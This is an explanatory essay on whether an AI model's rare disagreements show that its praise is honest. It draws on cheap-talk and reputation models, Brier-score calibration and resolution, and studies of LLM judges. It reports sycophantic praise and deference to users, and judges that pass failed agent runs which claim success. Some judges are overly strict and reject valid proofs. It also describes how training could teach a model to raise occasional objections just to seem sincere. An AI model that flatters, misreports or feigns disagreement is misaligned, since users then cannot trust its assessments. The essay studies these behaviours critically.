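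An adviser who wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the draft is like, has no such reason for candour. If the user can only revise a single estimate up or down, nothing this adviser says can be informative. But the adviser can sometimes compare two things credibly. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods, whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds.

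Similarly, a user could ask a flatterer which of two drafts is better. If the answer is truthful, the user should expect a quality of 2/3 for the better draft and 1/3 for the other, so the comparison is much more informative than praise from the adviser with b at 0.2. But Wolitzky warns that this truthfulness is fragile because it depends on the seller having no preference between the goods. A user who hints at a favourite draft gives a flatterer a reason to choose that one.

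### The unexpected verdict and the expected ones

Political scientists reached a related conclusion while studying how leaders choose advisers. In 1985 Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do well to consult a source that leans towards what they already favour. Myers (1998) applied this argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When an adviser who was expected to support a proposal opposes it, the leader gets a stronger warning of its dangers than a neutral adviser could give.

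Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, developed a version of Calvert's model in which this effect can be calculated. Suppose a project's unknown merit is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A neutral adviser calls it good if the merit is above zero, so "good" implies an average merit of 0.5 and "bad" an average of −0.5. An adviser who leans towards the project by 0.8 calls it good unless the merit is below −0.8. From this adviser, "bad" implies an average of −0.9 and "good" an average of only 0.1, so the lean makes the adviser's criticism very informative but their approval nearly uninformative.

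Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. Letterie and Swank found that the most useful adviser for someone deciding alone is one who leans the same way. A writer who will submit a manuscript unless it is terrible needs an adviser who objects only to terrible manuscripts, since no other objection would change the decision. But the user in the example wants to know how good nineteen old drafts are, and this adviser's silence about them is little help.

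Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, studied sources whose approval is ambiguous for a different reason. Such a source reports the truth when it knows the answer and otherwise gives the answer it favours. A source that favours approval therefore disapproves only when it knows that disapproval is correct, but it could approve out of either knowledge or ignorance.

Suppose half the drafts are sound and the source knows the answer for a share q of them. It objects to q/2 of all drafts, and the chance that an approved draft is sound is

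1 / (2 − q)

If the source always knows whether a draft is sound, an approved draft is 100% likely to be sound. If it knows one time in ten, it objects to 5% of drafts, and an approved draft is only 53% likely to be sound. A correct objection proves that the source sometimes knows, but the value of its approvals depends on how often it does.

### When one disagreement proves good faith

The user with nineteen compliments doesn't know whether the assistant is biased at all. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models this situation. The title refers to an adviser who opposes affirmative action for unprejudiced reasons but hesitates to say so because a racist would give the same advice. In another example, closer to the user's problem, a journal editor consults a referee who may be judging a paper on its quality or may be biased in its favour.

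When the model is applied to drafts, each draft is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The adviser forms an impression of it that is correct 80% of the time, then says yes or no. There is a 50% chance that the adviser is unbiased and wants the user to judge the draft accurately. Otherwise, the adviser is biased and wants the user to think as well of the draft as possible. The user hears the verdict, acts on it, and later learns whether the draft was sound. The same adviser and user then repeat the process with a new draft.

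Morris starts with the second round, when the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect. The unbiased adviser reports the impression truthfully and the biased one always says yes. If the draft is sound, the chance of a yes is the average of 80% and 100%, or 90%. If it is faulty, the chance is the average of 20% and 100%, or 60%. A yes therefore raises the probability that the draft is sound from 0.5 to

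0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

A no lowers it to 0.2, because only the unbiased adviser ever says no and that adviser's impression is wrong one time in five.

In this special case the user's inference is valid. One disagreement proves that the adviser is unbiased, even if the criticism turns out to be mistaken. If the adviser had no reputation to protect in the earlier rounds either, the user should also revise their estimate of the drafts it praised, which are now 80% likely to be sound.

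The unbiased adviser says yes to half of all drafts and the biased adviser says yes to all of them, so nineteen agreements in a row favour the biased adviser by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000 to 1. A single no would still prove that the adviser is unbiased, however many agreements there had been, because the biased adviser never says no. But if the biased adviser said no to even one draft in a million, nineteen agreements and one no would leave the user roughly undecided.

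### An adviser with a future to protect

A biased adviser has a reason to say no when the user will return with more drafts. Suppose that in the first round the unbiased adviser is still truthful and the biased one always says yes to drafts that seem sound, but admits half of the faults that it notices. The user begins with a 50% belief that the adviser is unbiased and updates it after learning how the draft turned out:

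| Adviser's verdict | Draft turns out to be | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | sound | 47% |
| Yes | faulty | 25% |
| No | sound or faulty | 67% |

An adviser who approves a draft loses credibility even if the draft proves sound, because biased advisers approve more often. Criticizing a draft increases the adviser's credibility whether or not the criticism is right. Morris proved that both effects occur in every equilibrium in which the first verdict is informative.

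A disagreement is now weaker evidence that the adviser is unbiased than it was in the final round, where it raised that probability to 100%, because a biased adviser no longer approves every draft. For the same reason, approval is now more informative. With these numbers, it makes the draft 68% likely to be sound, up from 60%. Morris calls this improvement the discipline effect.

How often a biased adviser admits a fault depends on how much trust it can gain and how much the later decision matters. In one of Morris's examples, the adviser's impressions are 75% accurate and the second decision matters ten times as much to the biased adviser as the first. The biased adviser mostly lies when the user's trust is very high or very low, because one verdict would hardly change that trust. Otherwise, it sometimes tells the truth to build trust. In another example, both decisions matter equally and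 the biased adviser always says yes, so a single no proves that the adviser is unbiased, even though a second decision follows.

Concern for reputation also affects the unbiased adviser, who wants the user to listen next time. If a draft seems sound, a truthful yes helps the user now but makes the adviser look biased. When future advice matters enough, the unbiased adviser is tempted to criticise sound drafts. The user then learns less from criticism, and a yes looks even more suspicious, which discourages the biased adviser from saying yes. Eventually both types of adviser say the same things regardless of the draft, so the user learns nothing about the draft or the adviser. Morris proved that this is the only possible outcome once the user's second decision matters enough compared with the first.

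The result depends on the user being unable to check the adviser's reasons. Morris notes that if advisers could later prove what they had seen, reputation could instead enforce honesty. An objection that points to two contradictory sentences nearly meets this condition, but a vague one such as "the argument doesn't quite work" does not. Good advisers are also more likely to stand out if they value telling the truth for its own sake, even when nobody will believe them.

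As Morris describes them, the earlier models of Sobel (1985) and Bénabou and Laroque (1992) assume that good advisers always tell the truth, while bad ones want the listener to make the wrong decision. Bad advisers still tell the truth sometimes, to build a reputation that they can exploit with later lies. A truthful objection can serve this purpose. For example, a person might criticise a friend's tie to make a later compliment more convincing. In that case, the objection gives the user little reason to trust the next verdict, especially if the objection concerned something minor and the next question is important.

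An adviser can sometimes gain by praising a draft even when praise looks suspicious. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, added to Morris's model a third round and a third type of adviser, who always tells the truth. Biased advisers may now criticise faulty drafts to pass for this truthful type. If they do so often enough, an unbiased adviser can stand apart from them by praising a faulty draft, though Chen and Ishida showed that this cannot happen with only two rounds. So giving the more suspicious-looking verdict isn't proof of bluntness either, because what a verdict reveals about an adviser depends on what the other types would have said.

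### Advisers who want to look competent

An adviser may also rarely disagree because they want to seem well informed. Chen and Ishida describe a model by Prendergast (1993) of "yes men", workers who conform to a supervisor's opinion because the firm can judge their performance only subjectively. The supervisor compares each report with their own view, so a worker who disagrees may look wrong even when right. Users who rate an assistant's comments on their own drafts are in much the same position as the supervisor.

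An adviser can be tempted to agree even when the listener will eventually discover the truth. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who want to appear accurate and have no interest in what the listener decides. In their simplest case, an expert's impression is right 80% of the time on average, and the expert doesn't know whether they are better or worse than that. The expert can be relied on to tell the truth only if the listener initially thinks a draft is between 20% and 80% likely to be sound.

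Suppose a draft is 90% likely to be sound and the expert notices an apparent fault. The odds that the draft is sound fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, which still leaves a 69% chance. The expert is more likely to look accurate by approving the draft, so the user never hears about the fault. If the user had been 90% sure that the draft was faulty, the same expert would have criticised it even after forming a good impression. The user learns nothing from either verdict. An expert with no wish to flatter anyone could therefore constantly praise a confident writer and criticise one who expresses serious doubts.

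Other experts gain by standing out. Chen and Ishida cite work by Avery and Chevalier (1999) and by Levy (2004, 2005) in which talented agents go against the majority to show that they have better information. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know their own ability may exaggerate their views if the listener expects them to report their considered judgement. Such experts disagree because they want to look clever, so their disagreement is little evidence of whether they would have praised a weak draft.

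### Does this apply to a trained model?

The advisers in these models choose their words to achieve a goal. Training can produce similar behaviour in a language model even if it has no such plan. If users rate an occasional objection highly, preference training can make such objections more common.

What the reward covers determines which of Morris's rounds is the better comparison. When raters compare two replies to one request, the reward doesn't include any trust an objection might build later. This resembles the final round, in which the biased adviser never says no, except that raters may immediately reward an objection to an obvious fault. If a developer instead rewarded a model for whether users returned over several months, an objection that made later praise more convincing could increase the reward. The model would then have something like the first-round adviser's incentive to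 disagree, though it wouldn't need to represent disagreement as a strategy.

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, applied the theory of cheap talk to chatbots trained on human comparisons. In their model, a human judge sees answers from two chatbots and chooses one. One chatbot has the information needed to answer correctly, the other has none, and each tries to maximize its chance of being chosen. The correct answer is a number from −1 to 1. The judge has a rough idea of it, which rules out some answers but is not always enough to tell the two chatbots apart.

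If the judge chooses at random when both answers seem possible, the uninformed chatbot does best by pandering with moderate answers, which the judge is less likely to be able to rule out. Hörner and Onuchic found that the judge can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer in such cases. The informed chatbot then tells the truth, and the uninformed one gives each answer as often as it would be correct across all questions. When the researchers relaxed some of the model's assumptions, the informed chatbot still told the truth, but the uninformed one could shift towards safer and more sycophantic answers.

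In the version without pandering, you can't judge whether an assistant is informed by how often it disagrees. The uninformed chatbot gives surprising answers exactly as often as the informed one, but its answers have no connection with the truth. Similarly, if 30% of a writer's drafts were faulty, an assistant that objected to a random 30% of them would disagree as often as a perfect critic, but the writer couldn't use its praise to tell which drafts were sound.

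Hörner and Onuchic's results are theoretical, but Shapira and colleagues' work with real reward models supports part of the mechanism by showing that rewards can increase disagreement as well as agreement. However, their work involved false beliefs, where disagreement was warranted. It didn't test whether a reward can also encourage unwarranted objections that make an assistant seem sincere.

A developer could test this by showing raters the same objection to a sound draft, once alone and once after nineteen compliments. If raters scored the objection higher after the compliments, training on whole conversations could teach a model to object occasionally, whether or not the draft deserved it. Users who treat a single disagreement as proof of sincerity would reward that behaviour.

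## Can an assistant's praise be well calibrated and still say almost nothing?

It can. Suppose a user shows an assistant 100 drafts, 70 of them sound, and it replies every time that the draft is 70% likely to be sound. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the drafts turn out to be sound, but they don't help the user decide which drafts to send out.

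A second assistant gives 60 of the same drafts a 95% chance of being sound, and 57 of those are. It gives the other 40 a 32.5% chance, and 13 of those are sound. This assistant is also perfectly calibrated, but the user can act on its answers because they separate good drafts from bad ones, a property called resolution.

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, combines the two qualities. It takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a sound draft, 0 for a faulty one), squares it, and averages the results, so lower scores are better. The first assistant scores

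0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and the second scores about 0.116. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divided the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate b and equals b(1 − b), which is 0.21 for these drafts whoever reviews them. To find the other two parts, group the drafts by the probability they received. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that was sound. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. For the second assistant, resolution is

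0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.094

which accounts for its whole advantage. Here are five assistants reviewing the same 100 drafts:

| What the assistant says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every draft | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 95% for every draft | 0.063 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 95% for the better 60, 32.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| 99% for the same 60, 80% for the rest | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.207 |
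| 74% for 95 drafts, 0% for 5 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.184 |

The assistant that says 99% or 80% flatters, and it scores hardly better than the one that says 70% every time. But a user who kept records would discover that its "80%" meant about one chance in three, and its verdicts would then be as useful as those of the assistant that says 95% or 32.5%. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. Consistent exaggeration therefore does less lasting damage than uniform praise.

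The last row is the pleasing assistant from the earlier calculations. If it turned its verdicts into honest probabilities, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would be only an eighth of the 0.21 that a perfect judge would achieve. Nearly all of that resolution comes from the five drafts it criticises, because its rare disagreements move the user's belief much further than its agreements do. The share of resolution that comes from disagreements exactly equals the agreement rate, so an assistant that agrees 95% of the time provides 95% of its resolution in the other 5% of its verdicts.

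Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended this division to every proper score, meaning any score on which forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. It also showed that a better-informed forecaster has higher resolution.

### How often do models notice faults?

Most of the evidence comes from model judges, language models that developers use to check the work of other models. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether every piece of feedback was valid, and human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

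If we treat those limits as exact, a judge accepts valid feedback 96% of the time and invalid feedback 75% of the time, so acceptance multiplies the odds that feedback is valid by only 1.3. It rejects invalid feedback 25% of the time and valid feedback 4% of the time, so rejection multiplies the odds that feedback is invalid by about 6. As with the stool test, an objection is much stronger evidence than an approval. If 70% of a writer's drafts were sound and a critic had these rates, the critic's approval would raise the chance that a draft was sound to 75%, and its criticism would lower that chance to 27%.

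The weakness is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, such a judge would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. It would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (92.5%). Because invalid feedback is so rare here, the judge would reject more valid pieces (37) than invalid ones (19), so even a rejected piece would probably be valid.

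Newer models detect more faults, though how many depends on the work. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to judge 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics that experts had already marked. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models on records of AI agents carrying out computer tasks, where the judge had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. They also assembled a harder set, mostly from records on which their human annotators had disagreed. The likelihood ratios below follow from the rates that the three groups measured:

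| Judge and material | Accepts sound work | Rejects faulty work | Acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by | Rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, program feedback | 84% | 54% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, proofs | 94% | 49% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, proofs | 96% | 38% | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.5, proofs | 79% | 73% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agent records | 91% | 89% | 8.2 | 10.0 |
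| Claude Opus 4.8, harder agent records | 70% | 70% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 judges agents in a balanced way but is very lenient with proofs. A user who had found its approval trustworthy on one kind of work would be wrong to assume the same about another. Even within one kind of work, its approval was much weaker evidence of quality when the faults were well hidden.

Sun and colleagues found that, across all 27 judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its run. When the researchers removed that text, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they altered the screenshots. A failed run that ended with a confident claim of success was therefore especially likely to pass. A draft with a convincing conclusion might benefit in the same way, although nobody in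 this experiment was asking about their own work.

Some models are instead too critical. GPT-5.5 rejected many valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues traced nearly all of those mistakes to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the older DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of 300 proofs in a separate test of proof checking. A user would learn as little from its objections as from another assistant's constant praise.

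A correct objection may also rest on a poor reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that adequately matched the experts' analysis. So in about a quarter of its correct rejections, it didn't properly identify what was wrong. A user who confirms that the twentieth draft is faulty should also check that the fault is the one the assistant described.

### Why high agreement and consistency can mislead

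Developers often validate a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, and compared the results with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

(p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

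A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of one means perfect agreement. The pleasing assistant from the earlier example gives the right verdict on 75% of drafts, but an assistant that approved a random 95% of them would be right 68% of the time. The pleasing assistant's kappa is therefore only 0.07/0.32, or 0.22.

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs that people have compared, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure also excludes comparisons that people called ties, which makes the judges' task look easier. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred answer, the average gap was only about 10 points.

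Norman and colleagues also asked each judge the same questions repeatedly and swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with repeatability above 0.95, yet both strongly favored answers in one position. Because every pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. Repeated praise for the same draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft deserves it.

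The direction of a judge's errors can change while its accuracy barely changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a "leniency" figure for each judge, apparently the share of its errors that let a wrong answer through. GPT-5.5 had 96.8% accuracy and 82% leniency with a basic prompt, and 97.0% accuracy and 50% leniency with a longer one. The longer prompt made the judge's approvals more informative and its objections less so, a change that readers would miss if they looked only at accuracy.

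### Does an assistant's stated confidence help?

An assistant's stated confidence could in principle distinguish good work from bad, which plain approval doesn't do. Ideas that got "I'm 95% sure this works" would then succeed more often than ideas that got "I'm 70% sure this works". The evidence for this is mixed, and the smallest models do worst.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied Murphy's division to small open models answering factual and mathematical questions. They compared the confidence a model stated with how consistently it answered when asked the same question ten times. On 842 questions for which they had both measures, the results after calibration were:

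| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated but had half the resolution. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and their calibrated confidence mostly stayed close to that figure, much like the assistant that calls every draft 70% likely to be sound. A developer who compared only calibration error would have picked stated confidence, the less useful signal.

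The confidence figures also depended on how the researchers asked. When the models had to give a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. In more than a quarter of those cases, the same model declined to answer when a wrong answer would lose it points. The number had almost no correlation with that decision and correlated only weakly with the model's choice among labels such as "certain" and "mostly guessing".

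Other work on small models found even less variation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats this as a measurement failure, because no later correction can distinguish between answers that all received the same number.

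Larger models can do better, particularly after they have worked through the problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. Resolution can be measured here as how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The result was 50% before solving, the same as guessing, and 79% afterwards. The improvement on factual questions was modest. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tested models on software development questions and found that accuracy rose with stated confidence for every model, although all of them were overconfident. So high confidence from a capable model is some evidence that its answer is correct, especially if it has first worked through the problem, but users shouldn't read the figure as a literal probability.

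These studies asked models about their own answers to questions with known solutions. Confidence in a verdict on someone else's essay may behave differently.

### Do grades bunch at the top?

If an assistant gives nearly every draft nine out of ten, its grades have little resolution, even if the drafts really do average nine. Sun and colleagues found something close to this when they asked judges to grade successful agent runs on how well the agent's actions matched the task. The judges gave the top grade almost regardless of the run. They were better at ranking runs than at choosing the right grade, so their grades left out some of the information they had. Their ranking was still weak, though. With efficiency included, the best judge scored about 67% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

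Studies of essay grading do not show the same generosity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kundu and Barbosa in which models graded essays lower than human graders did, and later work in which models penalised small errors that people overlooked. But scores can bunch together even when the average is low. A grader that gave every essay five out of ten would be harsh, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. A model grading essays is also in a different position from an assistant whose user has just said they are really proud of their work.

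### How a user's opinion changes the verdict

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far such remarks move an assistant. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim but giving no new evidence for it. Two other models then estimated how much belief the prompt and the reply each expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted

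log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The Pander Score is the average β, multiplied by 100. At zero, the user's attitude makes no difference on average. At 100, the reply moves as far as the user does.

To see what the scores mean, take a claim that the assistant treats as 50% likely when the user seems neutral. If the user now seems 90% sure, the user's odds have risen ninefold, and the assistant's rise by a factor of 9^β. The fitted averages imply these replies:

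| Model | When the user asks a question | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 82% |

Every one of the 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, even though the researchers kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. The models' ranking was fairly stable, but the size of their scores depended on which models did the estimating. If the pattern carries over to drafts, an assistant might question an argument when asked whether it works, but not when asked to write the cover letter.

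Some movement towards a user's opinion is reasonable, because the opinion may itself be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to allow for this by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to someone else. About a fifth of GPT-4o mini's shift towards the opinion depended on its being the user's, and the rest also occurred when it was someone else's. For the smallest Llama model they tested, almost all of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's. That model also had the largest total shift, which would move a 50% estimate to 76%. Claude Haiku 4.5's shift would move it to only 54%.

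However, an assistant can resist a user's opinion without giving useful verdicts. The assistant that calls every draft 70% likely to be sound would have a Pander Score of zero. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will resist a user's opinion. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model to be sycophantic, and its calibration error rose by only 0.006, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

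An assistant could have good calibration and some resolution just by echoing the user. Suppose a writer likes half of her drafts, and 80% of those are sound, compared with 60% of the others. An assistant that could tell which drafts she liked, and said "80%" for those and "60%" for the rest, would be perfectly calibrated. Its resolution would be 0.01, compared with zero for the assistant that says 70% every time. But that resolution would all come from the writer's own judgement, so the assistant's praise would give her no new reason to think a draft was sound.

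## When does a disagreement fail to vouch for earlier praise?

The calculations so far assumed that an assistant catches the same share of faults in every draft. That share can depend on the kind of work, what the user seems to want and which version of the model is answering. If any of these changed between the praise and the objection, the objection may be correct and still be no evidence of whether the praise was deserved. The assistant also drops some objections as soon as the user questions them.

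### When the objection concerns another kind of question

Suppose the assistant praised the prose of nineteen essays and then objected that the twentieth gave the wrong year for a battle. An assistant that flatters people about their prose may correct dates just as reliably as an honest one. If so, the objection is equally likely from both and shouldn't change the user's view of the praise.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found habits of this sort in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On each of 25 topics, the user stated one position in some trials and the opposite in others, then asked whether the model agreed. The model agreed with plain falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. On seven other topics it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. For example, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better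 than cats.

Buchan chose those seven topics because the model had agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, so the 93% doesn't describe opinions in general. On some matters of taste, the model had a stable preference. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually rejected the opposite claim, so its agreement there doesn't look like flattery.

On settled facts, the model agreed with true statements about 96% of the time and with false ones less than 6% of the time, so its agreement multiplied the odds that a statement was true by at least 16. On the seven topics, it would have agreed with the user about equally often whichever side they took. Someone who tested this model with a flat-Earth claim and got a firm "no" would have learned nothing about its agreement on those topics.

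Research on models' internal activity suggests why an assistant can disagree with a user and still give unearned praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied agreement with a user's false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's internal activity over examples that showed it and over examples that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction that researchers can add to the model's activity to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it.

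The language model Qwen3-30B processes text in a series of layers. In the early layers, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, but by layer 25 they were almost unrelated. The direction for praise had little in common with either in any layer. Steering the model along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. The behaviours were less cleanly separated in a smaller Llama model, where steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rate of another behaviour by 7.9.

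A developer could therefore train a model to stop accepting false claims without reducing its flattery. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Its examples of praise were also artificial, because the researchers inserted compliments into answers, and they did not separate deserved praise from undeserved.

Some of the same researchers drew that distinction in a later study. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, gave models a description of a user together with something the user had said, and compared the praise in each reply with the praise that the situation called for. They measured the actual praise by adding up the strength of every praising sentence. They estimated the warranted praise as

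α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

where V is the quality of the user's contribution, from 0 to 1, and E is the quality one would expect from that user. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted α, β₀ and β₁ to their own judgements of model replies. Anything above the warranted amount is excess. "Great work" for a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer.

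By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 1.3% of replies to economics questions. Human annotators found a smaller gap, 29.6% against 3.8%. They found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning and in none of its replies about economics. The economics questions had right answers, but the quality of a moral argument, like that of most drafts, is partly a matter of judgement.

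People don't fully agree on what counts as excessive praise. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, matched the researchers' labels with an average kappa of 0.45. But some cases are hard to dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having "a poetic, contemplative quality".

Praise rose with merit, but far too little. From the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, the praise GPT-5.4 should have given rose about 200-fold, while the praise it gave rose about fourfold. Compliments on the user's insight were the least reliable. Depending on the model, they appeared in 19.5–44.0% of replies and were excessive in 17.2–43.0% of all replies, so nearly all of them were unwarranted. Praise for completing a task was excessive much less often. If an assistant corrects a writer's economics homework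 without flattery, the writer still has little reason to believe it when it calls an essay "nuanced".

Even on factual questions, an assistant that resists one kind of pressure may give in to another. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered a question correctly but switched when the user named a wrong answer. The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied one head's output from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

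In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the researchers changed how the user expressed the opinion, even when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. When the user named no answer and only asked whether the model was sure, four of the ten stayed the same. Some of the heads that mattered only in this case seemed to suppress the model's original, correct answer. The result fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models defer to stated claims straight after pretraining, but only later start giving up their answers when a user objects without naming another answer. An assistant that firmly rejects a user's wrong theory could therefore still give in when the user only sounds doubtful.

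An assistant's objection supports its earlier praise only if both concern the same kind of task. If it objects to a weak ending, users have some reason to trust its praise for the endings of other stories, but correcting a date gives them almost no reason to trust that praise.

### When the user wanted criticism

An assistant that aims to please will criticise a draft if the user seems to want criticism. Sharma and colleagues found this in their feedback test of models that are now obsolete, which commented more negatively on the same text when the user claimed to dislike it. Such a reply repeats the user's own opinion, even though it looks like a disagreement because it finds fault with what the user submitted.

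A direct request can have the same effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports Llama-3.1-8B's results on a version of this feedback test. A prompt designed to discourage sycophancy lowered the model's average score for positive feedback from 49.4% with its usual instructions to 25.3%, and its score for arguments from 54.5% to 13.6%. A more assertively worded prompt lowered the average to 34.9% but did not change the score for poems. These scores measure how favourable the comments were, so they can't show whether the model had begun to notice faults or had merely become harsher.

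Telling a model who wrote a text can also change its verdict. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when they weren't told the source, but this agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the statements to another language model or to a person of a particular nationality. The experiment did not test what happens when users say they wrote the text themselves, but its results make it less surprising that such a remark can affect the verdict.

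Buchan's study contains the clearest warning for someone who has asked for honesty once. The 93% agreement with both sides occurred when the prompt told the model it was a friend having a casual conversation. Agreement fell to 5% when Buchan asked about the same seven topics in neutral terms, and to 2% when the prompt described the model as an expert giving an honest assessment, because the model now agreed with neither side.

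A user might chat with this model for months, hear it agree with one opinion after another, and then ask for an honest assessment of the latest. If the model disagrees, the user may take this as proof that the earlier agreement was honest too, although the model would probably have rejected the earlier opinions if the user had asked for an honest assessment of them.

Requested criticism can even count against the assistant. In the earlier example, the honest assistant objected to 30% of drafts and the pleasing one to 5%. If the user asks for harsh criticism of the twentieth draft, the honest assistant might keep to its standard and still object 30% of the time, while the pleasing one obliges and objects 60% of the time. An objection is then twice as likely from the pleasing assistant, so it doubles the odds that the user has the pleasing one, from 331 to 1 after the nineteen compliments to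 662 to 1.

Users can prompt criticism without meaning to. Someone who writes "I'm not sure the middle section works" has revealed their own doubts, and Botas and colleagues' work on factual claims suggests that many models will move towards the user's view. A plain request for an opinion tends to encourage praise instead. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the user's message, excessive praise became more common in all four models they tested, rising from 7.1% to 15.2% of replies for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An assistant that objects when asked that question is going against this tendency.

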